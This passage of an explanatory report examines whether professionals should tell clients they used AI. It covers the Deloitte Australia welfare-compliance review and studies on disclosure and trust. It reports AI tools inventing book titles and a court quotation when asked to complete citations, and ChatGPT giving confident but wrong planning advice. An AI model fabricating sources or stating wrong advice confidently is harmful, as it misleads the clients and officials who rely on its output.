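Firms also want a return on their investment. If competition immediately took away every gain, the first firm to spend money on a better way of reviewing leases would earn little from it, and clients might wait longer for the improvement. The Supreme Court of Virginia gave some weight to such investment when it defended unchanged flat fees. The argument is strongest for a firm that built or carefully tested something its competitors lack. A firm that bought the same subscription as everyone else has taken less risk, so its clients can more reasonably expect the price to fall.

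A contract can give the firm a return on its spending for a limited time. For the lease review, a large client might agree to pay $3,000 instead of $4,000 for the first year and then invite other firms to bid. The firm would recover some of its spending, and the client would not depend on the firm's estimate of what AI saves. A client who needs only one lease review cannot offer such a contract and can only ask for the lower price now.

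## A consultant's report with undisclosed AI use

A client that does not know a firm used AI cannot ask for closer checking or a share of the savings. In 2025, an Australian government department agreed to let Deloitte use AI for one part of a review. The department learned about a second use only after a journalist asked about books that did not exist.

### The review and its false sources

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte Australia in December 2024 to examine the Targeted Compliance Framework and give independent advice on whether it followed the law. The framework consists of the rules and software that Australia uses to penalize unemployed people on income support who miss appointments or other obligations. The software can suspend payments with little human involvement, and the department had already found faults that affected at least 1,326 people,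 according to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the corrected version of its report. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) puts the price at A$439,000, or US$289,000.

Deloitte delivered its final report on July 4, 2025. The report's main finding was that the department could not trace the software's decisions to the legislation that was supposed to authorize them.

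On August 22, a journalist at the Australian Financial Review emailed the department about several of the report's sources. Fortune (2025) reported that a researcher, Christopher Rudge, had spotted the problems. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released the email under freedom of information law. It lists two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that also seemed not to exist. An article by Terry Carney was real but cited under the wrong title. Deloitte had cited it to support building the software in modules, but the journalist said it argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

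Five days later, the journalist sent a second email, asking about a court case. Deloitte had attributed two quoted sentences to "Justice Davis" at paragraphs 25 and 26 of *Amato*, a challenge to an earlier automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. In the email, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released separately, the journalist wrote that the judge was Justice Davies and that her order contained neither the quotation nor those paragraphs. This was more serious than a false book title because the department had hired Deloitte to find out whether its own automated decisions were lawful.

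### Two sets of AI tools

In a letter dated September 2, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte explained what had happened. The employment department had hired the firm through Finance's panel of approved consultants. Deloitte had used AI for two quite different purposes.

| AI tools | What Deloitte used them for | Did the client agree beforehand? | Did the corrected report mention them? |
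|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-based tools on the department's own cloud account | Analyzing the system's computer code | Yes | Yes |
| MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI platform, and ChatGPT | Shortening a summary of *Amato*; completing and formatting citations | No | No |

For the code analysis, Deloitte gave the department a proposal that covered the tools, risks and safeguards, and the department assessed it before agreeing. The other use came at the end of the project, when Deloitte staff gave the AI their full list of sources and their draft citations and asked it to complete the citations in a set style.

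Some of the errors fit that explanation. One of the nonexistent Crawford books had the same publisher and year as *The Automated State*, a real book. She co-wrote a chapter in it, which Deloitte cites in the corrected report. An AI asked to complete a partial citation could have kept the publisher and year and invented a title.

Deloitte sent the corrected report on September 26. Its methodology section names the code analysis tools but not MyAssist or the separate use of ChatGPT. Many readers took this section as the missing disclosure. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of an Australian Financial Review story, reports that the section helped lead Rudge to conclude that AI had invented the sources. He was right about AI, but the section named tools the client already knew about and omitted the ones Deloitte blamed for the errors.

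On September 8, the department had demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of its fee. It said the report had fallen short of professional standards and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about 22% of the price. The payment schedule set that amount, so it does not measure the harm the errors did.

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. This is plausible for most of the findings, because they rested on interviews, internal documents and the code. It is less convincing where a claim depended on a source that did not exist or was about something else. The corrections were also incomplete. The September version dates the published proceedings of a 2021 conference to 2001, and the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* page lists another round of corrections in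 February 2026.

### What earlier disclosure would have prevented

Telling the department about MyAssist and ChatGPT would not have stopped the tools from inventing titles. The department could have refused to allow them, but it probably would not have, because it had already approved AI for analyzing the code, and formatting footnotes sounds much less risky.

Disclosure would not have made Deloitte check its work either. The firm told Finance that its staff had reviewed AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte (2025) apologized on October 14 and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed." Searching for the Crawford books would have raised doubts that they existed. The report's disclaimer that Deloitte had generally not verified its sources independently hardly excuses citing a nonexistent book, though it might excuse repeating an error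 from a real one.

But earlier disclosure could have given the client a better chance of catching the errors. On July 1, three days before delivery, the department sent Deloitte a list of 12 faults in the draft, all broken links or problems with page numbers. An official who knew that AI had completed the citations would have had a reason to check whether the cited works existed. If 10 of a report's 100 references are false, looking up 20 references chosen at random gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one false one, and might take an hour.

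A client's check is still a weak substitute for the consultant's. After the journalist's questions, a line-by-line table of the references marked an article by Carney, supposedly in the *Monash University Law Review*, as "Accurate", but the corrected report places it in a different journal. The people checking missed this error even though they already knew the references were unreliable.

Disclosure would certainly have prevented Deloitte's two delays in telling the client about the AI use. Deloitte said nothing about the second use of AI before delivery. According to the department's September letter, Deloitte apologized for poorly transcribed citations when the errors came to light but did not tell the department that AI had caused them. Deloitte had meanwhile assured Finance that the department knew the cause. The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte* (2025) reported that the firm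 later had to correct that statement.

The second delay mattered because the cause of an error helps show where to look for others. A department that believes someone copied footnotes badly will check the footnotes. If the department had known on August 22 that AI had also shortened the *Amato* summary, it could have checked that page before the journalist asked about it. Deloitte was still investigating for part of that time, so it may not have known the cause at first, but its staff knew which tools they had used.

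### Choices the department never got to make

The department could not object to either tool. It had weighed the risks of the code analysis. It might have set a simple condition for the citations, such as requiring a person to open every source, or it might have accepted MyAssist but not ChatGPT.

The department also could not decide what happened to its information. The code analysis ran on the department's own cloud account. MyAssist runs on a private cloud that Deloitte manages, and the firm assured Finance that outsiders could not see what staff entered. It gave no such assurance about ChatGPT. The sensitive material was probably limited, since staff entered a source list and a summary of a public court case. But the report's sources included interview records and internal documents, so the list may have revealed that these existed. The department should have been the one to decide whether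 that mattered.

The lost chance to negotiate the price was probably worth the least. The department paid in instalments tied to deliverables, so any hours saved on formatting benefited Deloitte. If formatting the citations by hand would have taken 10 hours at A$250 an hour, the saving was A$2,500, less than 1% of the fee. The code analysis was a better reason to ask for a discount, and the department knew about it in advance. Deloitte proposed it partly to improve efficiency, but neither its letter to Finance nor the department's letter to Deloitte mentions a lower price.

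### What the government changed

The Australian government already had suitable contract terms when Deloitte delivered the report. Its Digital Transformation Agency had published optional model clauses on AI on March 17, 2025. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025) says the clauses could be used, for example, when a consultant prepares reports with AI. The main duty, which the French firm DDG quotes, requires a seller who intends to use AI to notify the buyer and "obtain the Buyer's prior written approval for such use."

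Deloitte's contract was almost three months older than the clauses, but the parties could have added them when they amended the contract on June 10, 2025. The department based its demand for repayment on quality and on Deloitte's internal policy, not on a contract term about AI, so the parties apparently did not add them.

In November 2025, the government announced that it would require consultants on two major panels, including the one that Deloitte used, to say whether they planned to use AI. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* describes another clause, under which consultants remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI.

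The Department of Finance then changed the panels' templates. An agency asking for quotes now chooses between two options:

- **It consents to AI.** The consultant must explain which systems it will use, how and how much, and how it will handle data. The contract then limits the consultant to AI systems the agency has approved and requires it to check their output and keep detailed records.
- **It does not consent.** The consultant may not use AI systems to deliver the work.

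The limit to approved systems matters more than the question about planned AI use. Deloitte's staff used MyAssist and ChatGPT at the end of the project, so a truthful answer about their plans six months earlier might not have mentioned either tool. Under the new terms, they would have had to ask before using them.

The terms cannot guarantee that staff will ask, since Deloitte's team had already ignored a company policy on telling the client. But a breach of contract gives the client a clearer claim to its money than a breach of the firm's own policy, and the records would help show what had happened. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* points out that the duty to provide records in the optional model clauses applies only while the supplier is using AI to deliver the services, so an agency may want to extend it. The questions about Deloitte's sources came seven weeks after the final report,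 when such a duty could already have ended.

Progress beyond the panels has been slower. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* set early 2026 as the target for adding AI terms to the government's general contracts. In May 2026, the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026) still listed that work as underway.

The UK government's *PPN 017* suggests that public buyers ask suppliers whether they used AI to write their bids. That question would not have exposed Deloitte's problem, which arose in the work itself.

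### What binds a consultant without a license

Unlike lawyers, most consultants have no licensing body that could require them to tell clients when they use AI. Deloitte's accountants may still answer to their professional bodies, but the firm described this review as advisory work outside Australia's auditing and assurance standards. A client therefore has to rely mainly on the contract, general law and the firm's own policies.

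A consultant could reasonably read some ordinary services contracts as permission to use AI without disclosing it. HWL Ebsworth's *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026) gives an example of a clause that lets the provider choose its own "tools, systems, processes, and subcontractors." The law firm's revised clause bans AI unless the customer consents in writing, and extends the ban to subcontractors.

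Australian government clients have extra protection from a Supplier Code of Conduct, which covers ethical behavior and business practices. Their contracts have had to include it since July 2024 unless the head of an agency decides otherwise, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026). If a supplier breaches the code, the agency can require it to fix the breach or can cancel the contract. In December 2025, officials said they could seek more money from Deloitte if it had breached the code, according to a newspaper story copied by Media Dragon (2025). Finance's regular reports to the Senate had shown no breaches by February 2026, but they cover only consultancy contracts worth at least A$2 million, so they would not include the Deloitte contract.

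**General law.** Australian consumer law guarantees that services will be provided with due care and skill, but a business or agency usually gets that guarantee only if the service costs no more than A$100,000 or is of a kind people ordinarily buy for personal use. A A$440,000 policy review meets neither condition, so the department would have had to rely on the contract's express terms or on the duty of reasonable care that courts usually imply.

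The ban on misleading conduct in business has no such price limit, and silence can count as misleading when a client could reasonably expect to be told something. The department would have had a fair argument, because Deloitte had asked permission for one use of AI and its client could easily have assumed there were no others. To win damages, though, the department would also have had to prove that the silence caused it a loss. Deloitte could have answered that the findings were sound, so demanding the final instalment back was much simpler.

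**The firm's own policies.** Deloitte's policy required staff to tell the client about AI use, which many contracts do not require. A client may never have seen such a policy and usually cannot enforce it unless the contract includes it. The department could press Deloitte over the policy only because the firm admitted breaching it. Deloitte could discipline its staff, and the partner responsible for the report was leaving by December, according to the story that Media Dragon copied. A smaller consultancy may have no AI policy, so its clients should ask for one before signing and make it part of the contract.

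## Whether disclosure or discovery damages trust

Professionals tend to lose some of their clients' trust when they disclose that they used AI, and more when someone else reveals it. A professional who thinks discovery is unlikely therefore has a reason to say nothing. Deloitte's client learned the full story only after a journalist asked questions, but journalists don't check most clients' reports.

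### Thirteen experiments on admitting AI use

The best-known evidence comes from Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, who published 13 experiments in 2025 as *The transparency dilemma*. Participants judged people or organizations that either disclosed using AI for a task or did not, and consistently put less trust in those that disclosed it. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results:

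| Who judged | Whom they judged | What the AI did | Drop in trust after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A professor | Grading | 16% |
| Investors | A firm | Advertisements | 18% |
| Clients | A graphic designer | Design work | 20% |

EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*, an article by the two researchers, lists other experiments involving routine emails, job application letters and estimates of tax refunds. Legal analysts and hiring managers were among the participants who showed the effect. *Should You Tell Clients You Use AI?* (Clemens, 2026), a guide for freelancers, adds performance reviews, tax advice and a market research report. The tax and research tasks come closest to what accountants and consultants sell.

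According to the journal's summary, *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, the researchers also found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and that the effect went beyond a general aversion to algorithms. Trust also fell when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the output. A lawyer who tells a client "I checked everything" may therefore still lose some trust, though possibly less than with a bare admission of AI use.

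Participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate reacted less strongly, but frequent use of AI made no difference. Clemens reports a combined effect of 0.81 across the experiments but doesn't give its units, so the percentages in the table are easier to interpret. Clemens also reports 4,093 participants, while the university reports more than 5,000.

### Why an honest admission costs trust

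Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosing AI use reduces trust because it makes work seem less legitimate, meaning less proper for someone in that role. They wrote in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking.

In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Seventy-six had concerns and explained them in writing. Some called the practice unusual. Others thought the acquaintance was "taking the easy route" or found it insincere to judge people this way. The other 54, more than 40%, had no concerns.

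The researchers then ran an experiment with 94 people, who imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director fired a coworker. One group learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group, 15% lower than the 2.81 in the second.

The effect size was 0.46, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person who did not know about ChatGPT would trust the director more than a random person who did about 63% of the time. The effect is noticeable, but the two groups' answers overlapped considerably.

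The answers fit a sequence in which AI use seemed unusual, the director therefore seemed less committed and less authentic, and trust fell as a result. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment. But the researchers measured these impressions without varying them separately, so they cannot be sure of the order.

A dismissal letter is also unusually personal, and using ChatGPT to write one may seem callous in a way that using it to search leases does not. If the explanation is right, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes a normal part of professional work, and Schilke and Reimann think this may happen.

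### Admitting it or getting caught

In their thirteenth experiment, Schilke and Reimann compared trust in people who admitted using AI with trust in people whom a third party exposed. Clemens reports average trust scores of 3.15 after an admission and 2.49 after exposure, with an effect size of 0.64. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, an experiment on public health messages, likewise found "substantial damage" to the source's trustworthiness when AI use was revealed afterwards. It also found that people did not suspect AI in professional-quality messages if nobody mentioned it.

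Whether a self-interested professional should disclose therefore depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 18%, as in the investor experiment. A trust score of 3.15 after disclosure would then imply a score of about 3.84 for someone who said nothing and was never caught. Disclosure would lower that score by 0.69 points and exposure would lower it by 1.35, so silence preserves more trust on average unless the chance of discovery is above 0.69 ÷ 1.35, or about 51%.

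These figures measure trust rather than money, so disclosure may be a better choice than they suggest. A client who trusts a lawyer slightly less may keep sending work, while one who feels deceived may leave and demand a refund. Suppose disclosure costs the lawyer an average of $2,000 in future work and exposure costs $20,000.

| Chance of discovery | Expected cost of concealing | Cost of disclosing | Cheaper choice |
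|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $400 | $2,000 | Concealing |
| 10% | $2,000 | $2,000 | Neither |
| 30% | $6,000 | $2,000 | Disclosing |

Repeat business raises the risk that a client will discover undisclosed AI use. If each job carries a 2% chance of discovery, the chance of at least one discovery over 20 jobs is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A firm that works for the same bank every month therefore has much more to fear than a divorce lawyer who will never see the client again. A self-interested lawyer has the least reason to tell one-time clients, who are also the least able to detect AI.

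A professional who checks AI output carefully is less likely to be found out, and so has more reason to conceal using AI. Citations of invented books exposed Deloitte's use of AI, but if the footnotes had been correct, the question might never have come up. Clients who discover AI use often discover a mistake too, and then have reason to be angry about both the mistake and the concealment.

Freelancers seem to overestimate how easily clients can detect AI work. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, found that nearly two-thirds of the freelancers they studied thought clients could usually recognize it, but clients rated their own confidence in doing so at only 3.11 out of 5. The freelancers' belief discouraged them from disclosing their AI use. One assumed that clients could tell and took their failure to object as "a silent 'yes.'"

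Clients can also suspect AI without any disclosure. *Are you an AI?* (2026) examined 1,157 crisis counseling conversations in which the client suspected the counselor of using AI. In 601, the researchers found no clear trigger for the suspicion. Counselors usually reassured the clients, and 46% of clients became less suspicious, but about 9% ended the conversation or became hostile. Unlike most people in the experiments, these were real clients, but someone in a crisis has far more reason to care about reaching a human than a company buying shops does.

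### Legal advice from lawyers and from ChatGPT

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) tested how willing people were to act on legal advice. The researchers wrote 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, based on real ones people had asked online. Three lawyers, one for each subject, and ChatGPT answered them. Participants read nine answers from lawyers and nine from ChatGPT, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each.

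Participants in both experiments knew that some of the advice came from a language model. In the first experiment, half of the 100 participants also saw labels showing who had written each answer. The second experiment repeated the version without labels with 78 new participants.

| Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no labels | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.55 |
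| Experiment 1, with labels | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.15, not statistically significant |
| Experiment 2, no labels | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.37 |

Labels removed ChatGPT's advantage by making people more willing to follow the lawyers' advice, whose score rose by more than half a point. The score for ChatGPT's advice was also slightly higher with labels. If that pattern holds, people are more willing to follow advice when they know it came from a lawyer, and no less willing when they know it came from ChatGPT. However, the labeled and unlabeled groups contained different people, and the difference between their overall scores was not statistically significant.

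In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell which answers came from ChatGPT and did better than chance, so they were not simply mistaking its advice for a lawyer's.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether advice is right. One person asked about a metal fence that their council had rejected, and ChatGPT recommended complying. The lawyer explained that a fence of the permitted height normally needs no planning permission and that the rules do not restrict its material or color, except in cases such as listed buildings and conservation areas. A client who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up the fence unnecessarily.

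The study compared ChatGPT with lawyers. It did not compare lawyers who use AI with those who don't. A lawyer could have corrected the fence answer before the client saw it, and people might rate an AI answer corrected by a lawyer above one from either alone. One of the three lawyers was also on the research team, and all three worked unpaid, so their short answers may differ from what a paying client would get.

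### Patients who heard that AI wrote the message

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study of disclosure, which doctors at Duke University's health system ran in late 2023. They surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee, who read imaginary exchanges about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. Either a human or GPT-3.5 had written the reply, and a label attributed it to the doctor or to AI, or was missing. The researchers combined writers and labels at random, so some labels were false.

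Patients preferred the AI's replies, which tended to be longer and more detailed, by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. But an AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label, and by 0.09 compared with no label. The label's effect did not vary significantly with the seriousness of the topic.

The penalty for disclosure was therefore smaller than the gain from better messages. The researchers found no sign that the label's effect depended on who had written the reply, so subtracting the penalty from the gain gives a rough comparison. Honestly labeled AI messages would score about 0.17 points higher than honestly labeled human ones. Most patients were satisfied either way, 78% with an AI label and 82% with a human one.

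The Duke study may have found smaller drops than Schilke and Reimann in large part because it measured satisfaction rather than trust. People can be satisfied with a helpful message even if they doubt its sender. The Duke respondents were also older and more educated than the members who did not reply, and they rated hypothetical messages from a health system that most of them had used.

In a follow-up survey, 893 of the patients ranked five ways of disclosing AI. The most popular wording, which 33% ranked first, was that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools." Patients may like it because it describes the doctor as in charge, but it would mislead them if AI had written nearly all of the message and the doctor had barely read it.

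### Later studies disagree about when the penalty applies

The penalty has held up best in creative writing. *The authenticity penalty* summarizes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Disclosing AI use significantly lowered ratings in 14 of them. The underlying paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), found that the penalty also applied to work written with AI's help and that several attempts to reduce it failed. Authenticity explained much of the effect. Readers may care a great deal whose experience a short story expresses, but this hardly matters in a list of lease clauses.

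Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) also found a "clear 'AI penalty'" both for communication that AI wrote alone and for communication that people wrote with its help. The finding on AI-assisted communication is more relevant to professionals than the comparison between a lawyer and a chatbot, since most of them will say that AI helped.

By contrast, *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, found that telling machine learning experts about AI involvement raised their trust and their ratings of quality. Without disclosure, the experts looked for robotic phrasing and typical AI words to work out who had written a summary, and paid less attention to the science. Many of them also believed on principle that authors should disclose AI use, so they may have rewarded the honesty itself.

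That result suggests that disclosure damages trust less when readers already suspect AI use. Disclosure is bad news to someone who assumes that a lawyer read every lease by hand, but it may only confirm what an in-house lawyer who uses the same software every day already suspected.

Readers may also take a short label to mean more than it does. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the label "AI-generated" made both true and false headlines seem less accurate. The researchers thought readers took the label to mean that no human had supervised the work. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports mixed results in advertising and mentions focus groups that wanted more than a bare label for substantive uses of AI.

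*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Legal Decision-Making*, Tang's student project at Bowdoin College, would be the most useful study for lawyers, but it has so far reported only its design. It randomly assigned 356 people to read a legal case summary with one of four introductions. The first described purely human work, the second mentioned only AI assistance, the third warned that the AI had limited accuracy and no human oversight, and the fourth described human review. Participants then rated the firm's credibility and the monetary value of its services. Comparing the second and fourth groups would show whether mentioning human review restores trust.

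### What clients know and what they want to hear

Carvill's *The State of Client Trust in AI-Enabled Legal Services* reports a British poll in which 83% of consumers wanted transparency from law firms about AI, and 56% said that discovering undisclosed use would affect their trust. About two-thirds did not understand how law firms use AI. Asking for transparency in a poll is easy, though, and the experiments suggest that some of the same people would think less of a firm that provided it.

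The UK's Legal Services Board (LSB, 2026) asked a public panel about legal services that use AI. The panel's conditions included a minimum standard of accuracy, some human oversight, protection of personal information and a way to get redress. Members also wanted AI to take no consequential action without their informed consent. This last condition is narrower than requiring disclosure of every use, because it would cover AI sending a letter but not drafting one for a lawyer to check.

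Everlaw's 2025 survey of in-house lawyers found that many corporate clients still don't know whether their firms use AI on their work. Thomson Reuters' *AI in Professional Services Report 2026* found that fewer than a third of corporate departments knew, even though most wanted their firms to use it.

Firms and clients sometimes don't discuss AI because each is waiting for the other to raise it. In Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), about three-quarters of respondents thought firms should start the conversation. But 40% of professionals had heard from some clients that they should use AI and from others that they should not, which might make firms reluctant to ask clients what they want.

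Hwang and colleagues surveyed both sides of the freelance market, with 100 workers and 145 clients.

| View | Clients | Freelancers |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers should disclose AI without being asked | 25.9% expect it | 8.6% would do it |
| Disclosure is unnecessary | 40.7% | 53.8% |
| The freelancer may use AI | 78.1% | 65.6% |

Even among clients, more thought disclosure was unnecessary than expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked. Clients and freelancers differ on this, but many could still agree, and some freelancers may be hiding AI use from clients who would have allowed it.

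A ban on AI can make concealment worse. When the researchers showed another 100 freelancers policies that clients had written, those who read a ban often saw it as a reason to hide their AI use, because disclosing it would only confirm that they had broken the rule. Permissive policies made freelancers more willing to disclose. A client who wants to know about AI use may therefore learn more by allowing specific uses and asking for a record than by banning AI entirely.

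### Long relationships, expert clients and real bills

Schilke and Reimann's follow-up measured trust in strangers. A client who has seen an accountant prepare correct tax returns for ten years might trust the accountant almost as much after one sentence about AI. Disclosure could also damage trust more than it would between strangers if the client feels that the accountant had been hiding something for years. The researchers list established relationships and legal case review among the settings to test in future studies.

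Expert clients' reactions are also hard to predict from these results. The 2025 experiments included legal analysts, but judging a person in an experiment is different from choosing a law firm for a bank. Some banks now ask law firms how much AI saves them, and a firm that reported no AI use might lose more of these banks' trust than one that reported a lot. The machine learning experts' responses show that knowledge and professional norms can reverse the penalty, at least for research summaries.

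The lack of evidence on price matters most for billing. Disclosing AI use while cutting the price of a review from $4,000 to $900 offers the buyer something in return for any lost trust. If the price stays at $4,000, disclosure may also make the buyer feel unfairly treated. An experiment could test this by giving people the same lease report with different combinations of disclosure and price, then asking them to choose a lawyer for the next job. A better study would follow real clients for a year and record who stayed, who complained and what they paid.

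The older studies also used outdated AI. GPT-3.5 wrote the Duke messages, and much better models are now available. Patients who have since used AI for their own questions may be less bothered by a label disclosing AI use, or more likely to question why they need the doctor.

### Whether lost trust is a reason to stay silent

When a rule or contract requires disclosure, a lawyer can't justify silence by arguing that disclosure would harm the relationship and so wouldn't help the client. None of the ABA's six situations has an exception for clients who would react badly. A bad reaction may even confirm that the duty applies, because if the buyer trusts the lawyer less after learning that nobody read 32 of the 40 leases, the buyer evidently expected somebody to read them.

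The case for silence is stronger when the client's reaction is mistaken. The Duke patients preferred the AI's messages, yet an AI label made them less satisfied. A buyer who distrusts AI might likewise reject a well-tested AI review and pay more for a slower one that misses more clauses. Distrust can also make a whole market less efficient. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) found that in experimental markets for credence goods, those with human experts were generally more efficient than those with AI experts, partly because consumers trusted the humans more.

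But lawyers who stay silent to protect clients from the clients' own prejudice against AI also have a financial interest in staying silent. Silence also lets clients assume that a person wrote the work, as the Duke researchers suspect patients do unless told otherwise. A client who assumes this about a lease review has no reason to ask how it was checked or priced. The lawyer can correct an unfair view of AI by explaining how the software performed in tests and who checked the results. This may not win back all the client's trust, but the remaining trust will be based on an accurate account of the work.

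Cavalier and colleagues similarly argued that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that doctors should not add to the power they already have over patients by hiding relevant facts. Clients depend on lawyers and accountants in much the same way, though usually with less at stake than their health.

Professionals have a good reason not to announce trivial uses of AI, because disclosure can damage trust. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, disclosing AI use reduced trust even when AI had only proofread the work, and a client gains almost nothing from knowing that a professional used a spelling checker. Hwang and colleagues suggest a "disclosure ladder," with no notice for minor uses, a brief note for supportive ones, a summary of the process for substantive contributions and possibly advance approval for fully automated work. The ladder would need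 examples, because clients and freelancers in their study disagreed about what counts as minor. Freelancers saw drafting an email as minor, for instance, while clients thought it depended on the recipient.

Voluntary disclosure also puts honest professionals at a disadvantage. If one lawyer discloses AI use and loses clients to five who use it quietly, the clients end up with AI anyway and the honest lawyer has less work. A rule that applied to all six would remove most of that disadvantage, because clients could no longer mistake silence for work done by hand. Schilke and Reimann found a trust penalty under mandatory disclosure too, but comparing someone who discloses with someone who does not cannot show what happens when everyone must disclose.

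They warn that a mandate without strong enforcement would mainly burden the people who obey it, and they suggest using AI detectors to enforce it. A detector would be little use on a lease review, since a list of clauses looks the same whether a lawyer or an AI compiled it. It could also wrongly flag a memo that a lawyer wrote without AI. Firms' records of which tools they used on which documents would be better evidence, provided clients or regulators can ask to see them.
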